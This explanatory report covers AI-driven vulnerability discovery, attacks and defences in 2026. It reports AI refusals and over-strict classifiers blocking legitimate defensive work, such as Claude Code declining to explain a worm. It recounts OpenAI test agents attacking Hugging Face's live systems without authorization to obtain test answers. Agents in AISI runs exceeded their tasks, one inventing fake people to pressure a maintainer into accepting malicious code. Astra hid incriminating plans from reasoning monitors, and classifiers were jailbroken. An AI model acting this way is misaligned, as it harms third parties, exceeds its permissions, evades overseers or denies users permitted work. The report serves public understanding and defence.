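In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack, some of the agents attacked the real systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

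METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The agents began with login details that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed on the internet, which is one of the most familiar ways to break into a system. They then found and used at least two flaws that Hugging Face did not know about. At least one was of a long-established kind, in which a server treats text from an outsider as a command. On the four degrees of novelty, the attack was therefore probably a new combination of known steps that included new instances of known kinds of flaws.

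The agents used these flaws to run their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and gain full control of one. They took a limited amount of private data and obtained login details for the company's internal messaging system. According to OpenAI, Hugging Face's security staff and its own AI agents detected and stopped the activity. The attacking agents had also broken into a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform.

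The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. In August, it added two flaws that OpenAI's agents had used, one previously unknown and one already public. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Agents Exploited Linux Kernel Flaw on Company’s Own Systems* found no other reports of anyone exploiting the second flaw, so the agents' use of it may be the only reason it is in the catalogue.

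The agents were trying to find answers to test problems that they couldn't solve. Of the problems they discussed with each other, 93% had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Many agents kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed that their answers would not pass without further evidence. Their scores did not improve as a result.

This is the best evidence so far that agents can find new ways into real organisations. Hugging Face's systems had no planted route, people were defending them, and the company confirmed the attack. In its technical report, quoted by CyberScoop, OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a group of agents "acting offensively without authorization". According to Mother Jones, Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote that it felt more than halfway to a full-blown AI takeover. She was judging where the behaviour could lead. In this case,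 the agents were trying to get test answers, and Hugging Face was able to stop them.

The number of agents is less certain than the attack itself. METR's three investigators had too many records to read by hand, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part. They found it unreliable for this kind of work. They did not catch it lying but were not confident they would have noticed if it had.

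### Other unsanctioned attacks, real and simulated

Two independent testers reported more cases on 4 August, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026). One was the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), whose *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a hacking exercise with several models in late July. In 10 of the runs (8%), an agent took actions on the live internet that went beyond its task. AISI counted 19 of these actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

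In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several people and used them to pressure the project's maintainer to accept the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

The attempt was a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software that the real target relies on. The agent chose this method without being told to, but people had used it before. In 2024, a back door was found in XZ Utils, a widely used compression program. An apparently helpful contributor had spent years gaining the maintainer's trust, while other accounts, probably fake, applied pressure. The agent's attempt also targeted a person's judgement rather than a flaw in the code.

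AISI urges caution about its findings. It had given the models internet access and switched off some of the safeguards that apply in public use. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not complete the task without exceeding its limits. AISI also could not tell whether the agents always understood that the people and projects were real.

In September 2026, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The targets were open-source maintainers, according to Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. The model still attempted such attacks in a minority of cases when the instructions explicitly stated the task's limits, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra*.

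An increase like this may reflect the newer model's greater ability rather than a greater willingness to break rules. A weaker model may attempt fewer supply-chain attacks because it doesn't come up with them or can't carry out the steps. The simulated rate is also a poor estimate of the real one. A model that suspects it is in a simulation may behave more recklessly because nobody can get hurt, or more carefully because it thinks somebody is watching.

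### A year of public records

Individual cases don't show how common such attacks are. Lbath and colleagues looked for broader changes in the public catalogue of disclosed vulnerabilities and in CISA's list of exploited ones.

| Measure | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| CVE records, January to October | 39,638 | 89,749 |
| Records that name an AI system as finder | 268 | 2,290 by October |
| Different finders credited, January to October | 3,987 | 10,326 |
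| Share of credits that went to first-time finders | 51% | 70% |
| Share of records rated high or critical | 46% | 56% from July to October |
| Median time from record to listed attack | 2 to 5 days | 2 to 5 days |

The number of records rose by a factor of 2.3, and the increase sped up during 2026, with 4,302 records in January and 16,949 in October. Where Lbath and colleagues could date the faulty code, reports of severe flaws at least ten years old were 6 to 11 times as frequent from July to October as in 2025.

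AI probably contributed to much of this, but the records don't show how much. About 2.6% of the 2026 records name an AI system as the finder, which is a minimum because most records name no tool. Other changes, such as organisations becoming more willing to publish records for their own products, could also raise the total.

The share of credits going to first-time finders fell every year from 2022 to 2025, then jumped to 70% in 2026. Lbath and colleagues take this as a sign that people without an established record can now find vulnerabilities. But only 43% of the 2026 records name a finder, and some of the newcomers may be experienced researchers who had never received a public credit. Still, if thousands of newcomers can find and report flaws, others can probably find flaws without reporting them.

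Attacks did not speed up in the same way. For vulnerabilities that CISA listed as exploited within 90 days of their CVE record, the median delay was two to five days each year from 2022 to 2026. Each year, 24% to 30% of them were already listed by the day their record appeared. Public exploit code appeared slightly later than before, after a median of five days in 2026 compared with one or two days from 2020 to 2025.

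Other sources report that attacks are coming much sooner. Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* describes the time between disclosure and attack shrinking from weeks to days in the second half of 2025. Mandiant's average time from a patch to the first observed attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to five days in 2023. In 2025 it was an estimated minus seven days, meaning that the first observed attack came a week before the patch on average.

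These figures can all be right, because an average is much more sensitive to extreme cases than a median. Suppose attackers exploit nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth flaw 115 days before it. The median is five days, but the average is minus seven days. A few long-running zero-day attacks could therefore pull Mandiant's average below zero while the typical delay stayed the same. Most of the fall in Mandiant's figures happened by 2023, before language models were finding vulnerabilities in real software.

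### Why ability has not led to more visible harm

AI agents can find serious flaws and build exploits within hours, but the usual delay before an attack has hardly changed. Lbath and colleagues offer two explanations and conclude that the records aren't yet sufficient to distinguish between them.

Defenders may have kept up. The number of records that software makers issued for their own products rose by a factor of 2.8 in 2026, compared with 1.6 for records from outside researchers and reward programmes. Software makers have always had full access to their own code, so they may have benefited most from AI searches. When they find a flaw first, they can prepare a fix before any attacker knows about it. The typical time to fix a reported flaw also did not noticeably lengthen in 2026. But a fix protects only the computers that install it, and every published fix gives a system like exploit_agent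 something new to study, so defenders would also have to install updates quickly.

The other explanation is that attackers are not yet using AI on a large scale, or that records don't show it when they do. Attackers may have little reason to look for new flaws while stolen passwords and unpatched machines still work. Hindustan Times' *How AI turns a software update into a hacker's guidebook* reports that Mandiant wrote in March 2026 that it did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI. Current attack tools also produce a lot of noticeable traffic, and many exploits written by models don't work. Hundreds of faulty proofs of concept appeared online after PHP, a widely used programming language for websites, received fixes for two flaws in October.

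Cost may also hold some attackers back. Google's threat analysts consider the price of premium models and computing power one of the main barriers, according to Help Net Security. Some attackers avoid paying by stealing access. In 2026, Mandiant investigated several cases in which intruders ran AI models on victims' cloud accounts, and some victims faced fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in one day.

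Much of the harm would not appear in the records even if it were happening. A break-in with a stolen password needs no vulnerability, so it produces no CVE record. A flaw in one company's private website usually doesn't get one either. CISA lists a vulnerability only when it has reliable evidence of an attack, and investigators often can't tell whether the attacker used AI. The median delay also wouldn't change if attackers exploited twice as many flaws with the same spread of delays.

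Attacks that use new zero-days may take especially long to come to light. An older study that Lbath and colleagues cite found that zero-day attacks lasted 312 days on average before anyone disclosed the flaw. At that pace, a typical attack that began in August 2026 would not be discovered until about mid-2027.

The figures on delays may also stop too early. For 2026, they cover only vulnerabilities with records published by mid-July, before the PaperCut attack and the first known attacks with ARTEX. Google counted 22 zero-day exploits in August, compared with averages of 8 a month in 2025 and 11 a month earlier in 2026. If such exploits appeared independently at a steady rate of 11 a month, there would be 22 or more in only about one month in 440. But they tend to cluster, because one attacker may use several at once. It also isn't known how many of the 22 involved AI.

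Both explanations may be partly right, but the second has more direct support. Google has repeatedly seen attackers rely on old methods when newer ones were available, and there are clear reasons why new attacks would be slow to appear in the records. If slow adoption is the main reason, harm could rise quickly even if models stopped improving, because attackers would only need to make better use of the models they already have.

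## Which defences still work when the attack matches no known pattern?

Some computer defences recognise attacks or flaws that somebody has already recorded, while others restrict what any attack can do. The second kind can still help when an attack is new. For example, a hotel might show its guards pictures of every known lock-picking tool. The pictures won't help against a thief who gets into a room by a method nobody has heard of, but a safe in the room still protects the guest's passport because the thief has to open that too.

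### Defences that need a precedent

The first attack to use a zero-day gets past signatures, blocklists and scanners for known flaws, unless some other part of it, such as the address it comes from, is already on a list. Signatures match patterns from earlier attacks. Blocklists refuse files, addresses or accounts already linked to an attack. Scanners compare the software on a machine with the public catalogue of known flaws and report what is out of date.

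How well these defences work depends on which part of the attack is new. The exploit_agent system that Google reported in November writes new exploits for flaws that are already public. A signature for a different exploit may miss them, but a scanner will still report the outdated program, and updating it will stop every exploit that needs that flaw. Updates are much more robust than signatures if, as Dullien argues, a single flaw probably allows infinitely many exploits. Signatures and blocklists are still worth having, because most attackers seem to rely on old methods.

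### Defences that restrict any attack

Structural defences need no record of earlier attacks, because they act on something that many different attacks have in common.

| Defence | What it limits | What an unknown flaw may still allow |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe language | Access to memory outside the space meant for the data | A crash, or a mistake in the program's logic |
| Less exposed code | How much code an outsider can reach | An attack on the code that remains |
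| Isolation between parts | Movement from one part to another | Damage inside one part |
| Least privilege | What each account or program may do | Misuse of the permissions it has |
| Detection of unusual behaviour | How long an intruder goes unnoticed | Harm before anyone reacts |

A program written in a memory-safe language could still contain FFmpeg's slice-numbering mistake, but it would stop instead of writing outside the picture's memory. This protection works even if the developers don't know about the mistake.

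One change can also remove thousands of flaws. Gaynor, in *You can't bug fix your way out of the vulnpocalypse*, describes an old web application in which almost every database query let visitors insert their own commands. His team wrote a single function that handled queries safely, moved every query to it and banned all other ways of reaching the database. This fixed thousands of vulnerabilities within a week or two, without a review of each query, and kept them from coming back. Gaynor, who works for Anthropic, thinks fixes of this kind are possible for six of the ten leading causes of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025.

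Structural defences have gaps too. A memory-safe language would not have prevented the logic flaw that let criminals skip two-factor authentication. Barriers such as sandboxes are also software and can have flaws. Firefox's sandbox would have stopped both of Claude Opus 4.6's exploits, but a stronger model later escaped Chrome's sandbox.

Detecting unusual behaviour depends on knowing what is normal, and false alarms limit how well it works. Suppose a company's systems record a million events a day, ten of them caused by an intruder. A detector that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest will raise about 1,009 alarms, of which fewer than 1% are real.

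Known patterns can make these alarms easier to sort, because even intruders who get in by a new route usually have to explore the network, collect login details and copy data, and defenders know those steps well. OpenAI's agents used flaws that Hugging Face didn't know about, and Hugging Face still caught them. Anthropic compared malicious activity from 832 banned accounts with the ATT&CK catalogue, and all of it fitted an existing category. This supports the point only indirectly, because Anthropic chose accounts that had enough detail to classify, not ones that had used new flaws.

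### How good is the evidence?

Lbath and colleagues graded the evidence for 15 proposed defences. A "strong" grade requires a measured improvement in security in large-scale use, and the improvement must have either lasted several years or been confirmed by a second organisation. A "moderate" grade requires any measured result on real software. Evidence from a company selling the defence is not enough by itself for either grade. One defence earned a strong grade, six moderate and eight weak. The table gives some examples.

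| Defence | Grade | Best evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Memory-safe languages | Strong | Memory errors fell from 76% of Android platform vulnerabilities in 2019 to below 20% in 2025 |
| Less exposed code | Moderate | Removing unneeded parts of a kernel cut the code open to attack by 50% to 85% |
| Isolation between websites in Chrome | Moderate | Reports of the bugs it covers fell from nine to two in six months |
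| Automatic updates | Moderate | Silent updates reached half the vulnerable machines in 27 days, compared with 41 for manual ones |
| Least privilege | Weak | Expert advice only |
| Intrusion detection with language models | Weak | One vendor reports 80% precision over 120 days |

Most of the improvement in the Android figure is probably real. The figure is a share, so it could also fall because other flaws became more common, but to explain the whole drop, those flaws would have had to increase nearly thirteenfold, from 24 to 304 for every 76 memory errors. The improvement comes from writing new code in safer languages, though, and much of the world's old code is unchanged. Lbath and colleagues found that language models had translated at most a few thousand lines at a time into safe code, and the agents in the SafeLibs project reintroduced old flaws as they rewrote libraries.

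A weak grade means that evidence is missing, not that the defence fails. Nobody has measured how well least privilege works, although denying a printing program access to the payroll obviously makes sense.

Lbath and colleagues warn that none of the sources behind their grades tests a defence against an AI attacker. AISI's Zero Energy results, published a few weeks later, come closer to such a test. The network had several structural protections but nobody watching for intruders, and GPT-6.2 Astra beat it every time. AISI didn't compare versions of the network with and without each protection, so the results don't show how much any of them helped.

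### Decoys that waste an agent's effort

*Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* tested one newer defence directly against AI agents. The defence uses decoys, harmless code that looks vulnerable, to exploit the difficulty of checking a suspected vulnerability. No input will ever reach a decoy's dangerous step, which is easy for the owner to prove but hard for an outsider.

In one version, the owner picks two large prime numbers and publishes only their product, N, and another number, A. The program reaches the dangerous step only if someone supplies a number whose square leaves the remainder A when divided by N. The owner chooses A so that no such number exists.

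Suppose that p = 7 and q = 11, so N = 77, and that A = 6. Square numbers leave a remainder of 0, 1, 2 or 4 when divided by 7, never 6. If x² left a remainder of 6 when divided by 77, it would also leave 6 when divided by 7, because 77 is a multiple of 7, so no such x exists. Someone who knew only that N = 77 could still try every remainder, but the real N has 2,048 bits, which is too large for that, and the best known way to settle the question is to find p and q.

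In the experiment mentioned earlier, agents had three hours to search each of 70 versions of open-source projects. Adding five decoys to each version reduced their discoveries of real flaws by 38.7% to 60.4%. Qwen3.8-Flash had the largest drop, and warning it about decoys reduced that drop from 60.4% to 37.2%. With the warning, it also found fewer flaws in code without decoys, probably because it treated real flaws as possible decoys. In one run without the warning, the model identified a decoy as possibly fake but kept returning to it, and submitted five test files without triggering an error.

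All five models were open-weight and used the same scaffold, and each ran only once on each version of the code. Claude and GPT models refused the task, so the study excluded them. *Hardening JavaScript Programs against LLM-Based Vulnerability Detection* objects that an agent with enough budget will still reach the real flaw. If discoveries rose in proportion to effort, an attacker could offset the decoys by spending 1.6 to 2.5 times as much. The actual figure would probably be higher, because agents find the easiest flaws first, but a well-funded attacker could afford it.

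Adding the decoys took an average of 69 minutes per version, made the source code 13.8% longer and slowed the programs by less than 1%. The researchers didn't measure the burden on honest reviewers, which may be much larger. The agents in the study were doing an ordinary security audit, so volunteers and outside researchers who use similar agents would probably miss about as many real flaws as an attacker would. Some would report the decoys, and maintainers would have to answer those reports. Maintainers would also have to work around the extra code without altering the condition that makes it safe.

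A company could give its own reviewers a copy of the code without the decoys. An open-source project can't easily do this, because attackers could use a public clean copy too. Decoys therefore seem better suited to companies that ship readable code but review it themselves.

The JavaScript study's own defence rewrites a program so that agents misread it, for example by adding steps that appear to clean up an outsider's input but change nothing. After this rewriting, four agents found 52.0% to 60.7% fewer vulnerabilities in 40 applications, but the applications were 37% larger and took 11% longer to run. Neither defence removes a flaw, so the time the owner gains is useful only if somebody finds and fixes the flaw before an attacker finds it.

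### Finding the flaws first

Software owners can run the same search on their own code. OpenAI found a Firefox flaw during a safety evaluation, and Mozilla patched it two days before Pwn2Own Berlin, a contest for new exploits. Five of the six registered Firefox entries then withdrew, and nobody demonstrated a working Firefox exploit at the contest.

Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, measured the effect on a larger scale. In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave some large US organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. Mosk compared 13 of them with Chinese and Russian technology firms, which could not get the model. The firms with access more than doubled the number of vulnerabilities they disclosed, and they still fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. Outside researchers who had worked only on those firms'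 code shifted much of their effort and reported about two and a half times as many flaws in other companies' software.

The number of the firms' disclosed vulnerabilities that attackers exploited within a month did not change, but the share fell by about two-thirds, from 1.4%, because the firms disclosed more flaws. For example, 14 exploited flaws are 1.4% of 1,000 disclosures but 0.5% of 2,800. The study is therefore good evidence that publishing more flaws didn't give attackers more to exploit, but much weaker evidence that attacks became rarer. Mosk could also see when firms released fixes but not when users installed them.

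### Fixing what the search finds

The Zero Day Initiative passes researchers' reports of flaws to software makers, who have 120 days to fix them. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories, Lbath and colleagues found that the yearly median time to a fix was between 96 and 119 days from 2016 to 2026. The latest quarter's median was 148 days, but it covers only 28 cases. These medians also include only fixed flaws, so a growing number of unanswered reports would not affect them.

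The share of reports that lead to a fix varies far more. In the table, "curated" programmes send outside maintainers relatively few, selected reports, while "bulk" programmes send many.

| Programme | Type | Reports | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep | Curated | 87 | 94% |
| Google's Project Zero | Curated | 376 | 93% |
| FuzzingBrain | Curated | 62 | 58% |
| OSS-Fuzz | Part of the owner's workflow | 23,907 | 71% |
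| syzbot | Bulk | 8,387 | 26% |
| Anthropic, after review by an outside firm | Bulk | 1,871 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet | Bulk | 2,118 | 24% |
| XBOW | Bulk | 1,060 | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent directly | Bulk | 3,216 | 5% |

Maintainers fixed 58% to 94% of curated reports but only 5% to 26% of bulk ones. Syzbot, a fuzzing system for the Linux kernel, had a low fix rate before language models arrived, so they didn't create this gap. False reports can't explain all of it. In Patch the Planet, OpenAI's programme with Trail of Bits, engineers check every report before a maintainer sees it, yet maintainers had fixed only 24% by November. The programme began in June, so some reports were still recent. The programmes also differ in their targets and the severity of their findings.

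Programmes with a low fix rate can still produce many fixes. The two Anthropic programmes and Patch the Planet together led to 1,135 fixes, compared with 82 for Big Sleep. But they left 6,070 reports without a fix, and other people's agents may find the same flaws.

Checking reports is slow as well. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) notes that a model can write a convincing but wrong report in seconds, while an expert may need hours or days to review it. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports more than 29,000 candidate flaws, but people had been able to review only about 6,000 of them. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to slow down, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*.

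Users then have to install the fix. Lbath and colleagues cite a Verizon report that organisations had fully dealt with only 26% of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025. Niels Provos, who built the journal-keeping search system described earlier, argues in Resilient Cyber's *You Don't Need a Frontier Model to Find Zero Days* that AI discovery changes less than the headlines suggest, because companies already had more vulnerabilities than they could handle. If he is right, an organisation that can't keep up with the vulnerabilities it already knows about gains little from learning of more, and structural defences or automatic updates would help it more.

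### Will the flaws run out?

Mozilla has argued that AI could eventually end the era of zero-days, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. This would require flaws to be fairly scarce, because fixing 150 of them would leave attackers with little to exploit in a program that has 200, but would make almost no difference in one that has 20,000.

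The overlap between separate searches gives a rough estimate of how many flaws a program has. Suppose two teams each find 100 flaws in the same program. If 50 are the same, the program probably has about 200 (100 × 100 / 50). If only 5 are the same, it probably has about 2,000.

Different searchers seem to find the same flaws more often than before. An older estimate put the rate at which other people rediscover privately held zero-days at about 5.7% a year. In October 2026, three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks. The withdrawals from Pwn2Own may also mean that several teams had found the flaw Mozilla fixed. Valsorda, a software developer, writes that many bugs are "shallow" to language models, so if one person reports a flaw badly, another model will soon report it. But similar models may overlap only because they find the same easy flaws, in which case the formula would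 underestimate the total.

Past studies disagree on whether flaws become rarer as software matures. One found no clear decline in mature software, while another found a decline in OpenBSD after years of audits. R&D World's *Defenders have months, not years, to prepare for AI-powered hacking* reports that Mythos Preview found one flaw in curl in May, fewer than earlier AI tools had found. That could mean curl was running out of flaws, but by October its maintainer was describing a high volume of good reports.

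Mythos Preview led to more than ten times as many fixes in Firefox as Opus 4.6 had shortly before, so the earlier search had clearly missed many flaws that a better model could find. The attack chains that Anthropic published in October used further flaws in major browsers and operating systems, months after the makers of that software had gained access to Mythos Preview. Lbath and colleagues also see no sign in the public records so far that flaws are running out.

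New code adds new flaws. A reader of the Linux news site LWN (2026) argued that the surge of reports will clear a backlog only if developers examine new code just as carefully before accepting it. Suppose defenders remove 30% of a program's flaws each year while new code adds 100. The total will settle at about 333, since 30% of 333 is about 100. If checks on new code cut the additions to 50 a year, the total will settle at about 167.

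### Does attack or defence gain more?

Lbath and colleagues report that Anthropic expects defenders to gain the advantage over time. But in October, when it launched a programme to protect essential systems, Anthropic (2026) conceded that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

Others expect attackers to gain more. The Center for New American Security's *Tipping the Scales* (2025) argues that AI may increase attackers' existing advantage, because defenders must protect everything and an attacker needs to succeed only once. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) adds that defensive tools can look for flaws but struggle to predict how an attack will unfold. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the balance as uncertain and notes that defenders in critical sectors need reliable tools, while attackers can use whatever works.

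*Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) makes part of the dispute more precise. In its model, a defender invests first, and an attacker then decides how hard to search for a flaw. Let m be the rate at which the defender finds the flaw and μ the rate at which the defender repairs it. The attacker gives up once

mμ > θ, where θ = vr/c.

Here v is the value of a break-in to the attacker for as long as it lasts, r is how productive the attacker's search is, and c is the cost per unit of search effort. Below the threshold, the attacker gets in with probability 1 − √(mμ/θ). If mμ is a quarter of θ, that probability is 50%. Doubling the speed of repair reduces it to about 29%, and doubling the speed of discovery as well reduces it to zero.

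Faster repair deters an attacker as much as faster discovery does, and it also shortens any break-in that still happens. If AI makes the attacker's search ten times cheaper and the defender's discovery ten times faster, the two changes cancel out, and who gains depends on how quickly the defender repairs flaws. The model covers only a race for one flaw, though, and a real attacker can move on to another flaw or steal a password.

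It also treats the defender as a single organisation, but real defenders differ greatly. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre thinks AI can be a net benefit if defenders adopt it at least as quickly as attackers do. Poorly funded organisations with old systems may not adopt it that quickly. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, Schneier and David Lie point out that the largest software makers got access first, while makers of specialised software, such as that in medical devices and industrial controls, had to wait. A general-purpose search may do badly on such software, but an attacker who knows the field could guide it. AI could therefore make browsers much safer while hospitals and power stations become easier to attack.

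## Can access to the ability be limited?

If someone asks a model to read a payroll system's code and report any way an outsider could get in, the request looks the same whether they maintain the system or stole the code. Anthropic calls this the main difficulty with cybersecurity safeguards, because the scan that helps a defender find flaws can also be the first step of an attack.

New attacks make filtering even harder. A filter can look for known attack content, such as the code of a famous exploit, but a search without a template may contain no attack content until it succeeds. Until then, much of the search looks like ordinary debugging.

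Anthropic has drafted a framework for rating jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. SecurityBrief UK reports that, under this framework, a model that found Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library, before it became public in December 2021 would have given attackers a major advantage. A model that finds it today gives them none, because ordinary scanners can find it too. The most dangerous content is therefore what a filter is least likely to have seen before. A good filter may still recognise the purpose of a request even if the attack is new, but the companies' headline test results don't separate new attacks from old ones.

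### Why developers can't simply remove it

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes Claude Mythos Preview's hacking ability to its general skill at coding and reasoning. Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*.

If Anthropic is right, the ability didn't come from special training that a developer could leave out of the next model. A developer could remove vulnerability reports from the training data, which would probably make the model worse at recognising old kinds of flaw. It would do less to stop the model from finding flaws like the one in FFmpeg, which required asking whether a counter could ever reach a reserved value. Any careful programmer should ask that question, so a model that couldn't would also be worse at writing and repairing code. A company trying only to build a better coding assistant may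 therefore produce a model that is also better at attacking software.

### Refusals and classifiers

Companies therefore mostly leave the ability in the model and try to control its use. Refusal training teaches the model to decline harmful requests. In OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreak tests, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

That is a large improvement, but about one request in twelve still succeeded, so OpenAI adds other barriers, including a classifier, a separate system that checks for signs of misuse and can stop a response. If a classifier caught 90% of the requests that Astra failed to refuse, only 0.85% of the total would get through. The 90% is hypothetical, and the calculation assumes that the two barriers fail independently, when both may well miss the same innocent-looking requests.

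Anthropic uses classifiers to block some requests to Claude Fable 5, which it released to the public in June 2026. According to Anthropic, Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted, and is available only to selected defenders. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead. CyberScoop points out that Opus 4.8 also has impressive dual-use abilities, so the classifiers reduce the help an attacker gets but may not end it.

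Before the release, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for weaknesses in the classifiers. They made about 100,000 attempts in an estimated 1,000 hours, according to SC Media, and found no jailbreak that worked for every kind of request. They did find two that worked for particular, simpler tasks. This is good evidence that a casual attacker would fail, but 1,000 hours is only about six months' work for one person, and an intelligence agency could spend far more.

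Researchers at Amazon nevertheless identified a jailbreak for Fable 5. The US government also used its powers over exports to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 that summer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that the models returned with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. According to Anthropic, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Amazon's technique had still worked against the old ones, so even very strong safeguards can have gaps that their makers don't know about.

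This caution also disrupts legitimate work. The new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. Fable 5.1, a later version, launched with fewer mistaken blocks than Fable 5 had, but Anthropic says it will still block some harmless or borderline work. OpenAI warns that its checks can interrupt long tasks that have no obvious connection to security.

AI systems have refused to help some defenders with work the companies want to support. AppSec Santa (2026) describes asking Claude Code to explain part of a worm, a program that spreads from machine to machine. The worm targeted Claude Code, which refused to discuss it. *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) gives a similar account from a red team, a group that attacks an organisation with its permission. These accounts show that such refusals happen,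 but not how often.

### Evidence from actual misuse

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Attackers used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, but the company found no malicious cyber activity on Fable or Mythos.

That is consistent with the stricter safeguards working, but it is not strong evidence, because Fable had been public for less than three months of that period, Mythos had few users, and Anthropic can count only the misuse it detects. Attackers may also have had little need for the strongest models. A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage used the less guarded models to target more than 20 organisations, and a criminal group used them to take more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider. Restricting the best model may therefore keep new attacks rare for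 a while but have little effect on the much larger number of familiar ones.

### Vetting the user

If a request doesn't reveal its purpose, a company can check who is asking. Anthropic does this mainly through Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026 with eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free use of Mythos Preview. hugobowne's *Project Glasswing* says the classifiers monitor these partners' work for misuse but don't block it.

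Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members on 2 June, from more than 15 countries and from industries such as water, power and healthcare. Anthropic wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had safeguards robust enough for a general release, and that making them both strong and precise was a major challenge. It announced Fable 5 a week later, and seems to have made the classifiers strong by giving up some precision, since it called them "stricter than would be ideal".

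In October, Anthropic replaced this arrangement with three levels of special access. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out who can have each.

| Access | Who can get it | Main condition or limit |
|---|---|---|
| General | Anyone | Classifiers may stop work such as malware analysis and exploit validation |
| Defense | Organisations and individuals | Applicants prove their identity and describe their security work |
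| Red Team | Organisations only | Stricter security requirements |
| Specialized | Organisations only | Anthropic reviews each new applicant in depth with the US government |

Anyone can still use the general models to search their own source code for vulnerabilities. But reviewers often need to validate an exploit to find out whether a suspected vulnerability is real, and the classifiers may interrupt that step. A volunteer maintainer without special access could end up with a long list of suspected vulnerabilities and no proof that any are real. Unproven reports are already one of the main burdens on open-source projects.

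Independent researchers can apply only for the Defense level, however skilled they are. Anthropic is more cautious with companies that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police, because those customers might use the ability for other purposes. A consultant needs separate approval before using the special access on a client's systems. Anthropic aims to answer applications within seven business days.

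OpenAI similarly opened Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first, with wider access for defenders to follow through a programme called Daybreak Blue. It refuses a broader range of requests from accounts it considers risky. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI admits these limits will stop some organisations from doing legitimate work on their own weaknesses.

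There is little direct evidence that vetting reduces misuse. Mosk's study showed that firms with early access disclosed more than twice as many vulnerabilities, which is a benefit to defenders but doesn't measure how many attacks vetting prevented. Vetting also fails if an outsider takes over an approved account. This is presumably part of the reason Anthropic has given Defense members until 15 December 2026 to adopt phishing-resistant logins and stop using API keys, the long-lived codes that programs use to identify themselves.

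Limiting access also gives AI companies considerable power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that they now help decide which defenders get the best tools. A company applying for access to these tools may have a competitor that already uses them.

None of this helps if the model attacks somebody without a malicious user directing it, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. OpenAI therefore also trains its models to stay within their task and monitors what they do. It built tests that tempted models to attack the surrounding systems instead of solving a hard problem. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. However, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating plans in its written reasoning, which makes monitoring less dependable.

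### When a model counts as too dangerous

The companies publish frameworks that list which abilities need extra protection. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, notes that every member treats advanced cyber threats as a key risk, but that thresholds for them are hard to set and test. The three leading developers have chosen very different thresholds.

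| Framework | Cyber threshold | Requires new attacks? | Requires hardened targets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, "Critical", first condition | "zero-day exploits of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems", with no human help | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, "Critical", alternative condition | "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets", from a high-level goal alone | Yes | Yes |
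| Google, "Cyber uplift level 1" | "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale" | No | No |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | None | – | – |

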